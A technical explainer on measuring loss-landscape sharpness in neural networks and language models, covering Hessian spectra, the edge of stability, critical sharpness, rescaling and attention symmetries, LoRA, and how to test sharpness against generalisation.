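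With curvatures of 100 and 1 again and equal starting components, the first step gives α₁ = 50.5 and β₂ = 49.5, and the second gives α₂ = 50.5. The small matrix has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Its eigenvalues are exactly 100 and 1, so two Hessian-vector products are enough to recover both curvatures.

In a model with billions of parameters, each Ritz value represents a group of eigenvalues, and its weight estimates the fraction of all eigenvalues in that group. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses these values and weights, ideally averaged over several random starting vectors, to approximate the whole spectrum. Almost all the computation goes into matrix-vector products. Granziol and Juarev measured an overhead of under 2% for everything else.

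### Ghost eigenvalues

Because of rounding errors, the directions gradually stop being perpendicular. The algorithm then finds some of them again and returns duplicate eigenvalues, known as ghosts. Granziol saw several within 25 steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and recommends fewer than 20 steps in general and about 10 for the largest models.

A very small weight in the estimated spectrum often identifies a ghost eigenvalue. A single real eigenvalue in a model with P parameters should have a weight of roughly 1/P, though this varies a good deal with the random starting vector. Granziol dismissed one outlier in a 1.5-billion-parameter model because its weight was 10⁻²⁷, far below the 1/P value of about 10⁻⁹. Ghosts have little effect on an estimate of the largest eigenvalue, but they make any count of large eigenvalues unreliable.

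Storing every direction and repeatedly removing the overlaps fixes this. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, running 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million parameters. The stored directions took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same number of steps would need over 33 terabytes. Without the stored directions, their calculation lost accuracy at around 100 steps, later than Granziol's experience suggests.

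The number of steps determines how much of the spectrum can be resolved. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which is a hundredth for ten steps and less than a millionth for 1,200. The published spectra of models with 70 billion parameters or more were computed with about ten steps, so they show the extremes and a spike near zero, with almost no detail in between.

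The two groups also got different results with 16-bit storage. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the directions in bfloat16 was accurate enough when the remaining calculations were in float32. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored the directions in a 16-bit format. The results probably differ because the first group wanted the largest eigenvalues and the second wanted the small ones too.

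### What the large spectra look like

Nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero, but it is hard to say how close, and this matters for the trace. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol's central Ritz value was 0.0145 on Wikipedia text and 0.0000011 on news. Multiplied by 70 billion weights, the first adds about 1 billion to the trace and the second about 80,000. But float32 numbers near 82,000, the size of the largest eigenvalue on the Wikipedia text, are 0.008 apart, so 0.0145 could easily be rounding error. It is safer to estimate the trace directly from zᵀHz, summing the products in higher precision.

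The large negative eigenvalues are more surprising, since they mean the loss curves steeply downwards in some directions. The data may partly explain them. For Pythia-12B, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the calculation used more of the model's own training data but remained on Wikipedia text.

Some negative curvature is normal. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found it throughout pre-training in models with up to 787 million parameters, though it was generally much weaker than the positive curvature. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones in a 1-billion-parameter model during training for very low-precision weights, which suggests that the weights were near a saddle point. Sharpness formulas that assume the weights are at a minimum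 may therefore fail for fine-tuned language models, even when the gradient is small.

### Treating each layer separately

Many methods for compressing or optimising models simplify the Hessian by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves a block-diagonal matrix with one block per layer. This preserves the trace, which uses only the diagonal, but can badly underestimate the largest eigenvalue. For example, if two layers have one weight each and the Hessian has rows (50, 50) and (50, 50), each layer alone has a curvature of 50, but moving both weights together gives a curvature of 100.

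Granziol and Juarev tested the simplification by computing Hv for a random v. They then compared each layer's part of the result with the same part computed with v set to zero in all the other layers.

| | Qwen-0.6B on Wikipedia text | 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 24 |
| Relative error | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.31 | 0.004 |

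Replacing the product with zeros would give a relative error of 1, so the simplification was barely more accurate than using zeros for the first model and less accurate for the second. The second result is weaker evidence against the simplification, because the fine-tuning used mixed precision, and rounding noise in the two products would also produce a cosine near zero and an error above 1.

Other researchers have described the Hessian as nearly block-diagonal. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites work linking this structure to the success of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. This description may be compatible with the cosine of 0.31 for Qwen-0.6B. If all the entries of the Hessian were of similar size with random signs, a test with 28 equal layers would give a cosine of about 0.19, so the higher value suggests that entries within a layer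 are larger on average. But 27 times as many entries link that layer to the others, and together they outweigh the entries within it.

This is a problem for anyone who measures the largest eigenvalue layer by layer to save memory. It also limits what we can conclude from measures like the one from Ju and colleagues, which adds up a separate curvature term for each layer.

### Power-law spectra and generalisation

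The whole spectrum might predict generalisation better than the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law, with the k-th largest roughly equal to λ₁k⁻ˢ, where λ₁ is the largest. With s = 1, for example, the tenth eigenvalue is about a tenth of the largest.

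Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. They claim that the power-law structure effectively predicts a language model's generalisation during training, whereas the usual sharpness measures, which often work on image networks, become nearly useless. According to the paper's abstract on the website of ByteDance's Seed research team, however, the structure predicts generalisation only "in some occasions".

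The claim concerns a given model as it trains. Test loss and many other quantities rise or fall steadily during training, so a correlation over time is weaker evidence than a correlation across separately fine-tuned models. Meterez and colleagues also found a power law, but only in the tail, below a separate group of large eigenvalues that mostly belonged to the model's output layer. The tail's exponent was the same for batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, so it can't be used to rank those models. It is unknown whether the exponent varies more between fine-tuned models.

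*Rényi Sharpness* proposes another measure based on the whole spectrum. Its premise is that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over the eigenvalues, which neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue measures. Such measures need more of the spectrum than ten Lanczos steps can resolve.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Curvature also limits how large a training step can be. In a valley with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 100 and η = 0.019, this factor is −0.9, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the bottom each time. With η = 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and they move further away with each step. In general, the weights diverge when λ is greater than 2/η.

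In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that in networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise steadily until it reaches this boundary, at about 2/η. They called this rise progressive sharpening. The eigenvalue then hovers at the "edge of stability" while the loss continues to fall unevenly. The sharpness of such a network therefore depends heavily on its learning rate.

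Adam scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the relevant matrix is the Hessian rescaled in the same way (the preconditioned Hessian). With Adam's usual momentum setting, the boundary is about 38/η.

The evidence is less clear for training with small random batches. Cai and colleagues found that language models were often at the edge of stability during pre-training, but not when the batch was small or the learning rate had decayed far enough. Meterez and colleagues argue that small-batch training has a different edge, where noise from the batches causes the instability. They tested for it by changing both the batch size and the learning rate, and concluded that most language-model training takes place at one of the two edges. Fine-tuning runs commonly end with a very low learning rate, so they may well finish below the edge.

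### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues turn this relationship around, using the largest safe step to measure the curvature. Given the direction Δ in which the optimiser is about to move, the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which L(w − ηΔ) is greater than L(w). Critical sharpness is

λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search for η_c needs only forward passes. It doubles an initial guess until the loss rises above its starting value, or halves the guess if it is already too large. It then bisects the interval between the last two values until the ends are within about 6% of each other.

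Suppose the true η_c is 0.013 and the first guess is 0.01. The loss is below its starting value at 0.01 but above it at 0.02, so η_c lies between them. Testing 0.015, 0.0125, 0.01375 and 0.013125 narrows the range to between 0.0125 and 0.013125. After six forward passes, the midpoint gives λ_c ≈ 156, compared with a true value of 154. Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six passes, because the estimate from one training step is a good first guess for the next.

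The quadratic approximation shows what λ_c measures:

L(w − ηΔ) ≈ L(w) − ηΔ·g + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ.

The right-hand side exceeds L(w) once η is greater than 2Δ·g / ΔᵀHΔ. Dividing 2 by this gives the directional sharpness,

λ_dir = ΔᵀHΔ / Δ·g.

In plain gradient descent Δ is the gradient itself. If cᵢ is the gradient's component along the i-th principal direction of the Hessian, then

λ_dir = Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ² ≤ λ_max.

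Directional sharpness is a mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient components, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue. It equals the largest only when the gradient lies entirely along the direction of greatest curvature. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and gradient components of 1 and 3, directional sharpness is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, although the largest eigenvalue is 100. The same result holds for adaptive optimisers with the preconditioned Hessian, but only approximately for Adam because of momentum.

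Kalra and colleagues compared the measures on small image networks. When each step used the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped to the edge of stability. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In a language model with about 100 million parameters trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, critical sharpness followed the largest preconditioned eigenvalue throughout the learning-rate schedule but stayed lower. Critical sharpness is therefore a good indicator of trends within a run, but it is less clear that it would rank separate models in the same order as the largest eigenvalue.

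They then measured public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Critical sharpness fell early in pre-training, then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and through a further stage of 50 billion tokens. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raises the edge of stability, so one would expect this rise. The rise does not show that the model was at the edge, because the measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, which shifts the threshold.

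### Measuring a finished checkpoint

Measuring critical sharpness requires an update direction, which a finished checkpoint doesn't include. Adam's direction depends on running averages of past gradients, which Kalra and colleagues did not have for OLMo-2. They rebuilt the averages by computing gradients for 100 steps without changing the weights, then averaged their measurements over the next 100 steps. This takes far more compute than six forward passes, but still a modest amount for a single model.

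The choice of direction matters more than the amount of compute required. Two models with identical Hessians can have different critical sharpness because their gradients point in different directions. Changing the optimiser, its settings or the batch size changes the measured value for the same weights. A fair comparison between fine-tuned models would therefore keep these the same when measuring each model, even if the models were trained differently. Near a minimum, the gradient on the full dataset almost vanishes, so the direction mostly reflects which examples were in the batch. If the chosen direction initially raises the loss, η_c is zero and critical sharpness is infinite.

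For finished models, the largest eigenvalue and the trace are easier to interpret because they depend only on the weights, the data and the loss. In the table, "product" means a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as two gradient passes.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | The eigenvalue furthest from zero | About 5 products from a warm start; 20 or more from a random one | May return a negative eigenvalue; slow if the top two are close |
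| Hutchinson's estimator | The trace | One product per random draw | Positive and negative curvatures cancel |
| Lanczos quadrature, directions not stored | Both ends of the spectrum | 10 to 20 products | Ghost eigenvalues; little detail near zero |
| Lanczos quadrature, directions stored | Most of the spectrum | Up to 1,200 products, and memory for as many copies of the model | Too much memory for models with billions of weights |
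| Largest eigenvalue of each layer | Curvature within single layers | A separate search for each layer | Misses interactions between layers |
| Critical sharpness | Curvature along the optimiser's next step | 5 or 6 forward passes, plus the cost of finding the direction | Depends on the optimiser and batch; can be far below the largest eigenvalue |

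## Correcting for weight rescaling, attention symmetries and output scale

Many different settings of the weights produce the same model, but their measured sharpness can differ enormously. Since these settings all generalise equally well, the differences in sharpness are misleading as a guide to generalisation. Most corrections change how we measure the size of a perturbation to the weights.

### The rescaling objection

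Take a network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂, with the loss

L = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)².

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, so they define the same function, with zero loss. At any minimum of this loss, the trace of the Hessian is θ₁² + θ₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The other eigenvalue is zero, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling the weights of any network with ReLU units can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU layer by α and dividing the weights leaving it by α therefore preserves every output. This rescaling divides the curvature of the loss with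 respect to the incoming weights by α² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights by α². At any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some choice of α makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

Measuring sharpness at a finite radius doesn't help. With ρ = 0.1, worst-case sharpness is 0.011 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), a perturbation of the same size can double θ₂ or set it to zero, and either raises the loss by 0.5. In a larger network, one can shrink a layer until a perturbation within the radius can set all its weights to zero.

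This proves that flat minima have sharp equivalents, but not that training finds them. Granziol (2020) replies in *Flatness is a False Friend* that the same rescaling can give the gradient any size, yet gradient descent works well, and that practitioners keep the parametrisation fixed. This reply is partly convincing for models fine-tuned from a single checkpoint, because they inherit nearly the same scales. But if those scales are imbalanced, they can still distort a ranking of the models by sharpness. Near (10, 0.1), almost all of the trace comes from curvature along θ₂, so small differences between models in that layer would outweigh larger ones elsewhere.

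### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure each weight's change relative to the size of that weight. Worst-case adaptive sharpness is

S_adapt(ρ) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is entry by entry. The average-case version uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| for weight i.

To see why rescaling has no effect, suppose that multiplying the weights entry by entry by a vector c never changes the function. Write any perturbation of the rescaled weights cw as cδ. Then:

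- L(cw + cδ) = L(c(w + δ)) = L(w + δ), so the perturbed losses are equal.
- |cδ|/|cw| = |δ|/|w|, so the two perturbations have the same relative size.

Both maximisations therefore run over the same set of losses and give the same answer.

At small radii, the correction amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, every entry becomes 1 at both points, so both traces are 2. Kwon and colleagues found that the correction raised the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap from 0.17 to 0.64 in their image networks.

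A weight of exactly zero can't move under this definition. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every |wᵢ| for stability, but the measure is then no longer exactly invariant. With a constant of 0.01, the traces in the example become 2.04 and 2.21. Keskar and colleagues had earlier scaled the sides of their box by |wᵢ| + 1, but this factor is only about 1.02 for typical weights of around 0.02, so it hardly changes the box.

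In some networks, the biases (the constants a layer adds to its outputs) can shift without changing the loss. Scaling the noise by the size of each bias makes sharpness depend on these shifts. Kwon and colleagues show that invariance to the shifts requires a fixed noise scale for biases, but sharpness is then no longer invariant to rescaling the biases.

Andriushchenko and colleagues list the rescalings that adaptive sharpness covers in a vision transformer:

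- **Normalisation and the next layer.** One can multiply the adjustable gain of a LayerNorm, which standardises a layer's inputs, and divide the following weights by the same number.
- **Queries and keys.** One can multiply the query matrix of an attention head by α and divide its key matrix by α.
- **A linear layer followed directly by LayerNorm.** One can multiply its weights by any positive number, because the normalisation removes the scale.
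- **The two layers of a feed-forward block.** This works only approximately, because the GELU function between them is not quite proportional. GELU(1) is 0.84, while GELU(2)/2 is 0.98.

Many recent language models instead use SwiGLU blocks, which multiply two parallel projections together after applying a non-linear function to only one of them. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that multiplying the other projection's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so adaptive sharpness corrects for this rescaling too.

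### The larger symmetry in attention

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, then scores pairs of tokens by the dot product of one's query with the other's key. The score for tokens x and y depends on the matrices only through xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ. For any invertible matrix A,

(W_QA)(W_KA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QAA⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ,

so one can insert A into the queries and cancel it in the keys. The value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, which determine what a token passes on once the scores are known, also enter only as a product. One can replace them with W_VA and A⁻¹W_O.

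Adaptive sharpness is invariant when A is diagonal, because A then only rescales each column, but not when A mixes columns. For example, let the query be q = (1, 0), the key be k = (1, 0) and the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves q·k at 1. The function is the same, but the trace of the rescaled Hessian falls from 2 to 1. The ordinary trace stays at 2 because rotations preserve distances. Scaling by weight size therefore removes the sensitivity to diagonal A but makes the measure sensitive to rotation.

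da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that these symmetries make half the weights of a single-head attention layer redundant. The share is smaller with several heads, because each head's A is smaller. In a layer with 12 heads of dimension 64, the size used in BERT-base, it is about 4%. Heads can also swap places, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes, but this only reorders the weights and doesn't affect any of the measures here.

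Current language models often have less symmetry between queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so the matrix A cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the remaining symmetry, one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates. For a head of dimension 128, this reduces the symmetry from 16,384 dimensions to 128. The value and output matrices keep the full symmetry, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms. Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, reduces the freedom further. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), all the heads in a group must share the same value-output rotation.

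*ARO* (2026) describes another symmetry, which spans the whole network. In models that use RMSNorm (a simpler relative of LayerNorm), one can rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer and adjust every matrix that reads or writes them, without changing the model's output. This rotation changes adaptive sharpness but not ordinary sharpness.

### Geodesic sharpness

da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measure sharpness in the resulting space. They consider any pair of matrices G and H that the model uses only through GHᵀ, such as W_Q and W_K. The method changes three parts of the definition of worst-case sharpness.

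**The length of a perturbation.** A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a change (ξ_G, ξ_H), and here it must give the same length at equivalent points. They test two:

inv: ‖ξ‖² = tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (HᵀH)⁻¹ξ_Hᵀξ_H]

mixed: ‖ξ‖² = tr[(HᵀH)ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (GᵀG)ξ_Hᵀξ_H].

If G and H are single numbers, the inv metric gives (ξ_G/G)² + (ξ_H/H)², the sum of the squared relative changes. The mixed metric gives (Hξ_G)² + (Gξ_H)², the sum of the squared changes that ξ_G and ξ_H would each make separately to the product GH.

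Some changes just move the weights between equivalent settings. The method keeps only the "horizontal" directions, which are perpendicular to those changes under the metric. When G and H are single numbers, a horizontal direction changes both by the same percentage.

**The path.** The metric varies from place to place, so the straightest available path, called a geodesic, is curved in ordinary coordinates. With single numbers and the inv metric, G moves to G·exp(ξ_G/G). Matrices have no known exact formula, so the method uses a second-order approximation,

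w + ξ − ½Γ(ξ, ξ),

where Γ describes how the metric changes near w. For G = 10 and ξ_G = 1, the approximation gives 10 + 1 + 0.05 = 11.05, and the exact value is 11.052.

Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss at the end of any such path whose starting direction is horizontal and has length at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the measures compare as follows on the two-weight example:

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
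|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.0107 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |
| Geodesic sharpness, inv metric | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| Geodesic sharpness, mixed metric | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Adaptive sharpness is the first-order version of this method. Correcting only for the rescaling of individual weights and dropping the curved term reduces the path to w + ξ and the limit to ‖ξ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, which is Kwon's definition. In tests on fine-tuned BERT models, da Silva and colleagues found that the new way of measuring length mattered most for the correlation with the generalisation gap. Dropping the curved term weakened the correlation slightly with the inv metric but much more with the mixed one.

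In a full transformer, they apply the method to the query-key and value-output pairs of every head and use adaptive sharpness for all other weights. The result is not invariant to the network-wide rotation, because adaptive sharpness scales each feed-forward weight separately. Their experiments used CLIP and BERT, which don't have rotary position encoding (RoPE). In a model with RoPE, the unmodified method would exclude query-key directions that change the function, so it could miss sharpness in those directions.

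The search uses Auto-PGD, as for adaptive sharpness, and needs gradients but no Hessian. Each step adds some matrix multiplications. The inv metric also requires solving a matrix equation to find the horizontal part of each step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the head dimension. With heads of dimension 64, this takes little compute, and da Silva and colleagues expect the forward and backward passes to remain the largest part of the computation.

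The method assumes that G and H have full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Otherwise GᵀG has no inverse. Trained query and key matrices usually come close to satisfying this but are not guaranteed to, so da Silva and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to GᵀG. Varying that multiple from 0 to 0.01 changed their BERT results only modestly. Adding it makes the invariance approximate, as Kwon's constant does.

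**Choice of metric.** The inv and mixed metrics both respect the symmetry, but they can give different measures of sharpness. If the product GH in the two-number example were ten times larger, the inv metric would allow changes to the product about ten times larger at the same radius, while the mixed metric would allow the same changes as before. Models with larger attention scores may therefore look sharper under one metric than under the other. da Silva and colleagues compare the choice of metric to preconditioning, the rescaling of directions that optimisers use. The mixed metric is easier to compute because it needs no matrix equation and its formula for length has no inverses. Reporting both is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

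### Invariant measures with a theoretical derivation

Scaling by weight size may look like a convenient patch, but it also follows from a PAC-Bayes bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, allow the noise in the bound to have a different standard deviation σ in each layer. If a layer's weights have length ‖W‖ and its part of the Hessian has trace h, the terms that depend on σ are

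hσ² + ‖W‖²/(2λσ²),

where λ is a constant from the bound. The best σ makes this sum proportional to ‖W‖√h. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies ‖W‖ by α and divides √h by α, so the result stays the same. Their full measure, normalised sharpness, chooses a separate noise scale for each row and column of every matrix.

This derivation fits fine-tuned language models poorly in two ways. It assumes non-negative curvatures, and its algorithm sets negative estimates to zero, but language models can have large negative curvatures. It also centres the prior at zero. Centring it on the pre-trained weights would replace ‖W‖ with the distance the weights moved during fine-tuning. Adaptive sharpness has a similar weakness, because it scales the noise by weight sizes that come mostly from pre-training. Tsuzuku and colleagues saw no benefit from centring the prior on the initial weights, but they were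 training networks from scratch.

Relative flatness starts from the features inside the network. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, choose one layer with weights w and call its inputs φ(x). Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ has the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights from w to w + wA, so robustness to changes in the features becomes a kind of flatness in the weights. The measure is

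κ = Σₛₜ (wₛ·wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ),

where wₛ is the s-th row of the weight matrix and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian linking rows s and t. For the second layer in the two-weight example, κ is θ₂²θ₁², or 1 at both points. Petzka and colleagues describe the measure as invariant to the rescaling of layers and neurons. It needs only one layer's Hessian, which saves a great deal of computation in a large model, but sharpness elsewhere enters only through its effect on that layer.

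The link to generalisation depends on the training examples representing the data well and on labels being locally constant, meaning that a small change in the features does not change the correct answer. The theory also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. These assumptions are reasonable for classifying photographs, but they fit next-word prediction less well because a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways. *FAM* (2023) used relative flatness as a training penalty to make networks flatter. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) pushed networks towards sharper solutions and found that this delayed generalisation, including in small fine-tuned language models.

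### Output scale

None of these corrections removes the effect of a classifier's confidence. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Once the model classifies the training examples correctly, larger logits push this loss towards zero, and the curvature falls with it.

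For a two-class model with one weight w and an input of 1, the loss on a correctly classified example is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ):

| w | Loss | Curvature | Curvature × w² (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

All three models make the same prediction. Adaptive sharpness falls more slowly than ordinary curvature, but it still goes to zero.

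Granziol used this effect to construct a counterexample to the claim that flatter solutions generalise better. Weight decay keeps weights small, so it should make solutions sharper even when it improves accuracy. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, increasing the weight decay from 0 to 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% and the largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. This loss surface has only one valley, so the difference can't be due to training finding a different kind of minimum. The accuracy gain is small, but a one-hidden-layer network showed the same pattern with a larger one, from 94.4% to 96.7%. Fine-tuned models that differ in weight decay, label smoothing or number of epochs probably differ in confidence too, and their sharpness will partly reflect this.

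The usual remedy is logit normalisation, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced and Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted. For each example, it divides the logits by their standard deviation across the K classes before computing the loss:

f̃(x) = f(x) / √[(1/K) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²],

where f̄(x) is the mean logit. The logits (4, 1, 1) have a standard deviation of 1.41 and become (2.83, 0.71, 0.71), and so do (40, 10, 10). Scaling the output layer therefore no longer affects sharpness, and models with different training losses become easier to compare.

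Tsuzuku and colleagues call their choice heuristic, since other normalisations would also remove the scale. In their tests on image networks trained with varying proportions of random labels, normalised sharpness had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary Hessian trace. But they used normalised logits for one measure and plain cross-entropy for the other, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of logit normalisation from that of weight scaling.

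Normalisation has other limits:

- **Two classes.** The two normalised logits always differ by exactly 2, whatever the model's confidence. The loss is 0.127 for a correct answer and 2.127 for a wrong one, so small perturbations that flip no prediction give a sharpness of exactly zero.
- **A different loss.** Training minimised ordinary cross-entropy, so the weights are generally not at a minimum of the normalised loss. Its slope may then dominate worst-case sharpness at small radii.
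- **Large vocabularies.** A language model has tens of thousands of logits per token, nearly all for words with negligible probability. These words largely determine the standard deviation, so shifts in their logits can change the normalised loss without noticeably changing the predictions.
- **Test loss.** Scaling the logits leaves test error alone but changes test loss, because overconfident mistakes are expensive. If the aim is to predict test loss, or a gap measured in loss, confidence is part of what one wants to predict.

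Andriushchenko and colleagues report sharpness with and without normalisation, and the two versions sometimes show different trends. Normalisation makes the most sense when the outcome is classification error and there are more than two classes.

### Which weights to perturb in a LoRA model

In a LoRA model, the trained addition to a frozen matrix W₀ is a product BA. For any invertible matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A give the same product, so LoRA has the same symmetry as attention. Dividing B by 10 and multiplying A by 10 leaves the model unchanged, but a given amount of noise in B then changes the merged matrix W₀ + BA ten times as much.

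Measuring sharpness over the merged weights removes this ambiguity, since the merged weights depend only on the product of the LoRA factors. The attention symmetries remain, so the merged model still needs the corrections above. Measuring over the factors requires an invariant metric, such as those in geodesic sharpness. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, where the rank assumption fails, and after a short fine-tuning run B may still be small enough to cause numerical problems.

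The two measurements also cover very different sets of perturbations. Changing the factors by ε_B and ε_A changes the merged matrix by

Bε_A + ε_BA + ε_Bε_A.

*Bi-LoRA* reports that the last term was more than 10,000 times smaller than the others during flatness-seeking training of the language model T5-base. The remaining terms are limited to the column space of B and the row space of A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, these changes span 65,472 of nearly 17 million dimensions, or 0.4%. Li, He and colleagues (2024) add in *Flat-LoRA* that B tends to stay small, so ε_B A dominates and the changes effectively span even fewer dimensions.

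Sharpness over the factors can therefore miss steep directions in the other 99.6%. In *Bi-LoRA*, this changes the ranking of training methods. The paper fine-tuned T5-base to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Applying SAM to the factors gave the flattest landscape over the factors, but the paper's own method gave a flatter one over the merged weights. The plots average five runs and show the loss along random directions, so they give little information about worst-case sharpness.

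Sharpness measured over the merged weights can miss differences between adapters. Only about 0.4% of the squared length of uniform random noise falls in directions that small changes to the adapter's factors could produce. The rest falls in directions the adapter cannot easily reach, where much of the curvature may come from the pre-trained model and be nearly the same for every model in the pool. Sampling error could then hide a real difference between adapters.

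Li and colleagues prefer the merged weights because the model uses them at inference, but the factors describe the same function, so this reason alone doesn't settle which to perturb. The better choice depends on why flatness should help. A PAC-Bayes bound for LoRA can put its prior and noise on the factors alone, with W₀ fixed, which favours measuring sharpness over the factors. To test how well the finished model tolerates arbitrary changes to its weights, such as rounding, the merged weights are the right ones to perturb. Comparisons between LoRA ranks also favour the merged weights, because the number of factor weights changes with the rank.

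There is little evidence on which measurement predicts generalisation better. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA. Until someone compares the two measurements on the same models, it makes sense to report both, with a separate range of radii for each.

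## How to test whether sharpness predicts generalisation

Researchers test whether sharpness predicts generalisation by training many models on the same task, measuring how sharp each one is, and checking whether the flatter ones do better on new data. Calculating the correlation is simple, but it is harder to choose a fair set of models and to tell whether the correlation arose by chance or from a training setting that affects both sharpness and generalisation.

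### The procedure

1. Build a model pool by fine-tuning one pre-trained checkpoint many times on the same examples, changing the random seed or settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay.
2. Choose the outcome (test error, the generalisation gap or OOD error) before looking at any results, and evaluate every model on the same held-out examples.
3. Measure every model's sharpness on the same training examples, with the same loss, type of perturbation and radius.
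4. Match the models' training losses, or at least record them.
5. Compute a rank correlation between sharpness and the outcome.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models that share a loss landscape. They therefore don't compare models with different architectures or sharpness measured on different examples, because changing either changes the landscape. The training runs may still differ in data augmentation.

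Step 4 matters because stopping early can raise worst-case sharpness and usually shrinks the generalisation gap. A pool that mixes models stopped early and late can therefore show a correlation between the two that only reflects when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues set their training-loss threshold at 0.01 and dropped the few networks that never reached it. They estimated this loss from 100 random batches, so the true values still varied slightly, and even that variation had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap. Fine-tuning runs usually last a fixed number of epochs instead. In that case, one can restrict the comparison to models with similar training losses and check how well training loss alone predicts the outcome.

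Measured test error is noisy too. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one model is right on 40 of those examples. The difference between their test errors then has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of half a point is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Kendall's τ on five models

Kendall's τ takes every pair of models and checks whether sharpness and the outcome put the two in the same order:

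τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

Here are five invented models, from flattest to sharpest:

| Model | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10% |
| B | 0.2 | 12% |
| C | 0.4 | 11% |
| D | 0.5 | 15% |
| E | 0.9 | 13% |

There are ten pairs of models. B is flatter than C but has a higher error, and the same is true of D compared with E. In the other eight pairs, the flatter model has the lower error, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A positive τ means that flatter models tend to have lower error.

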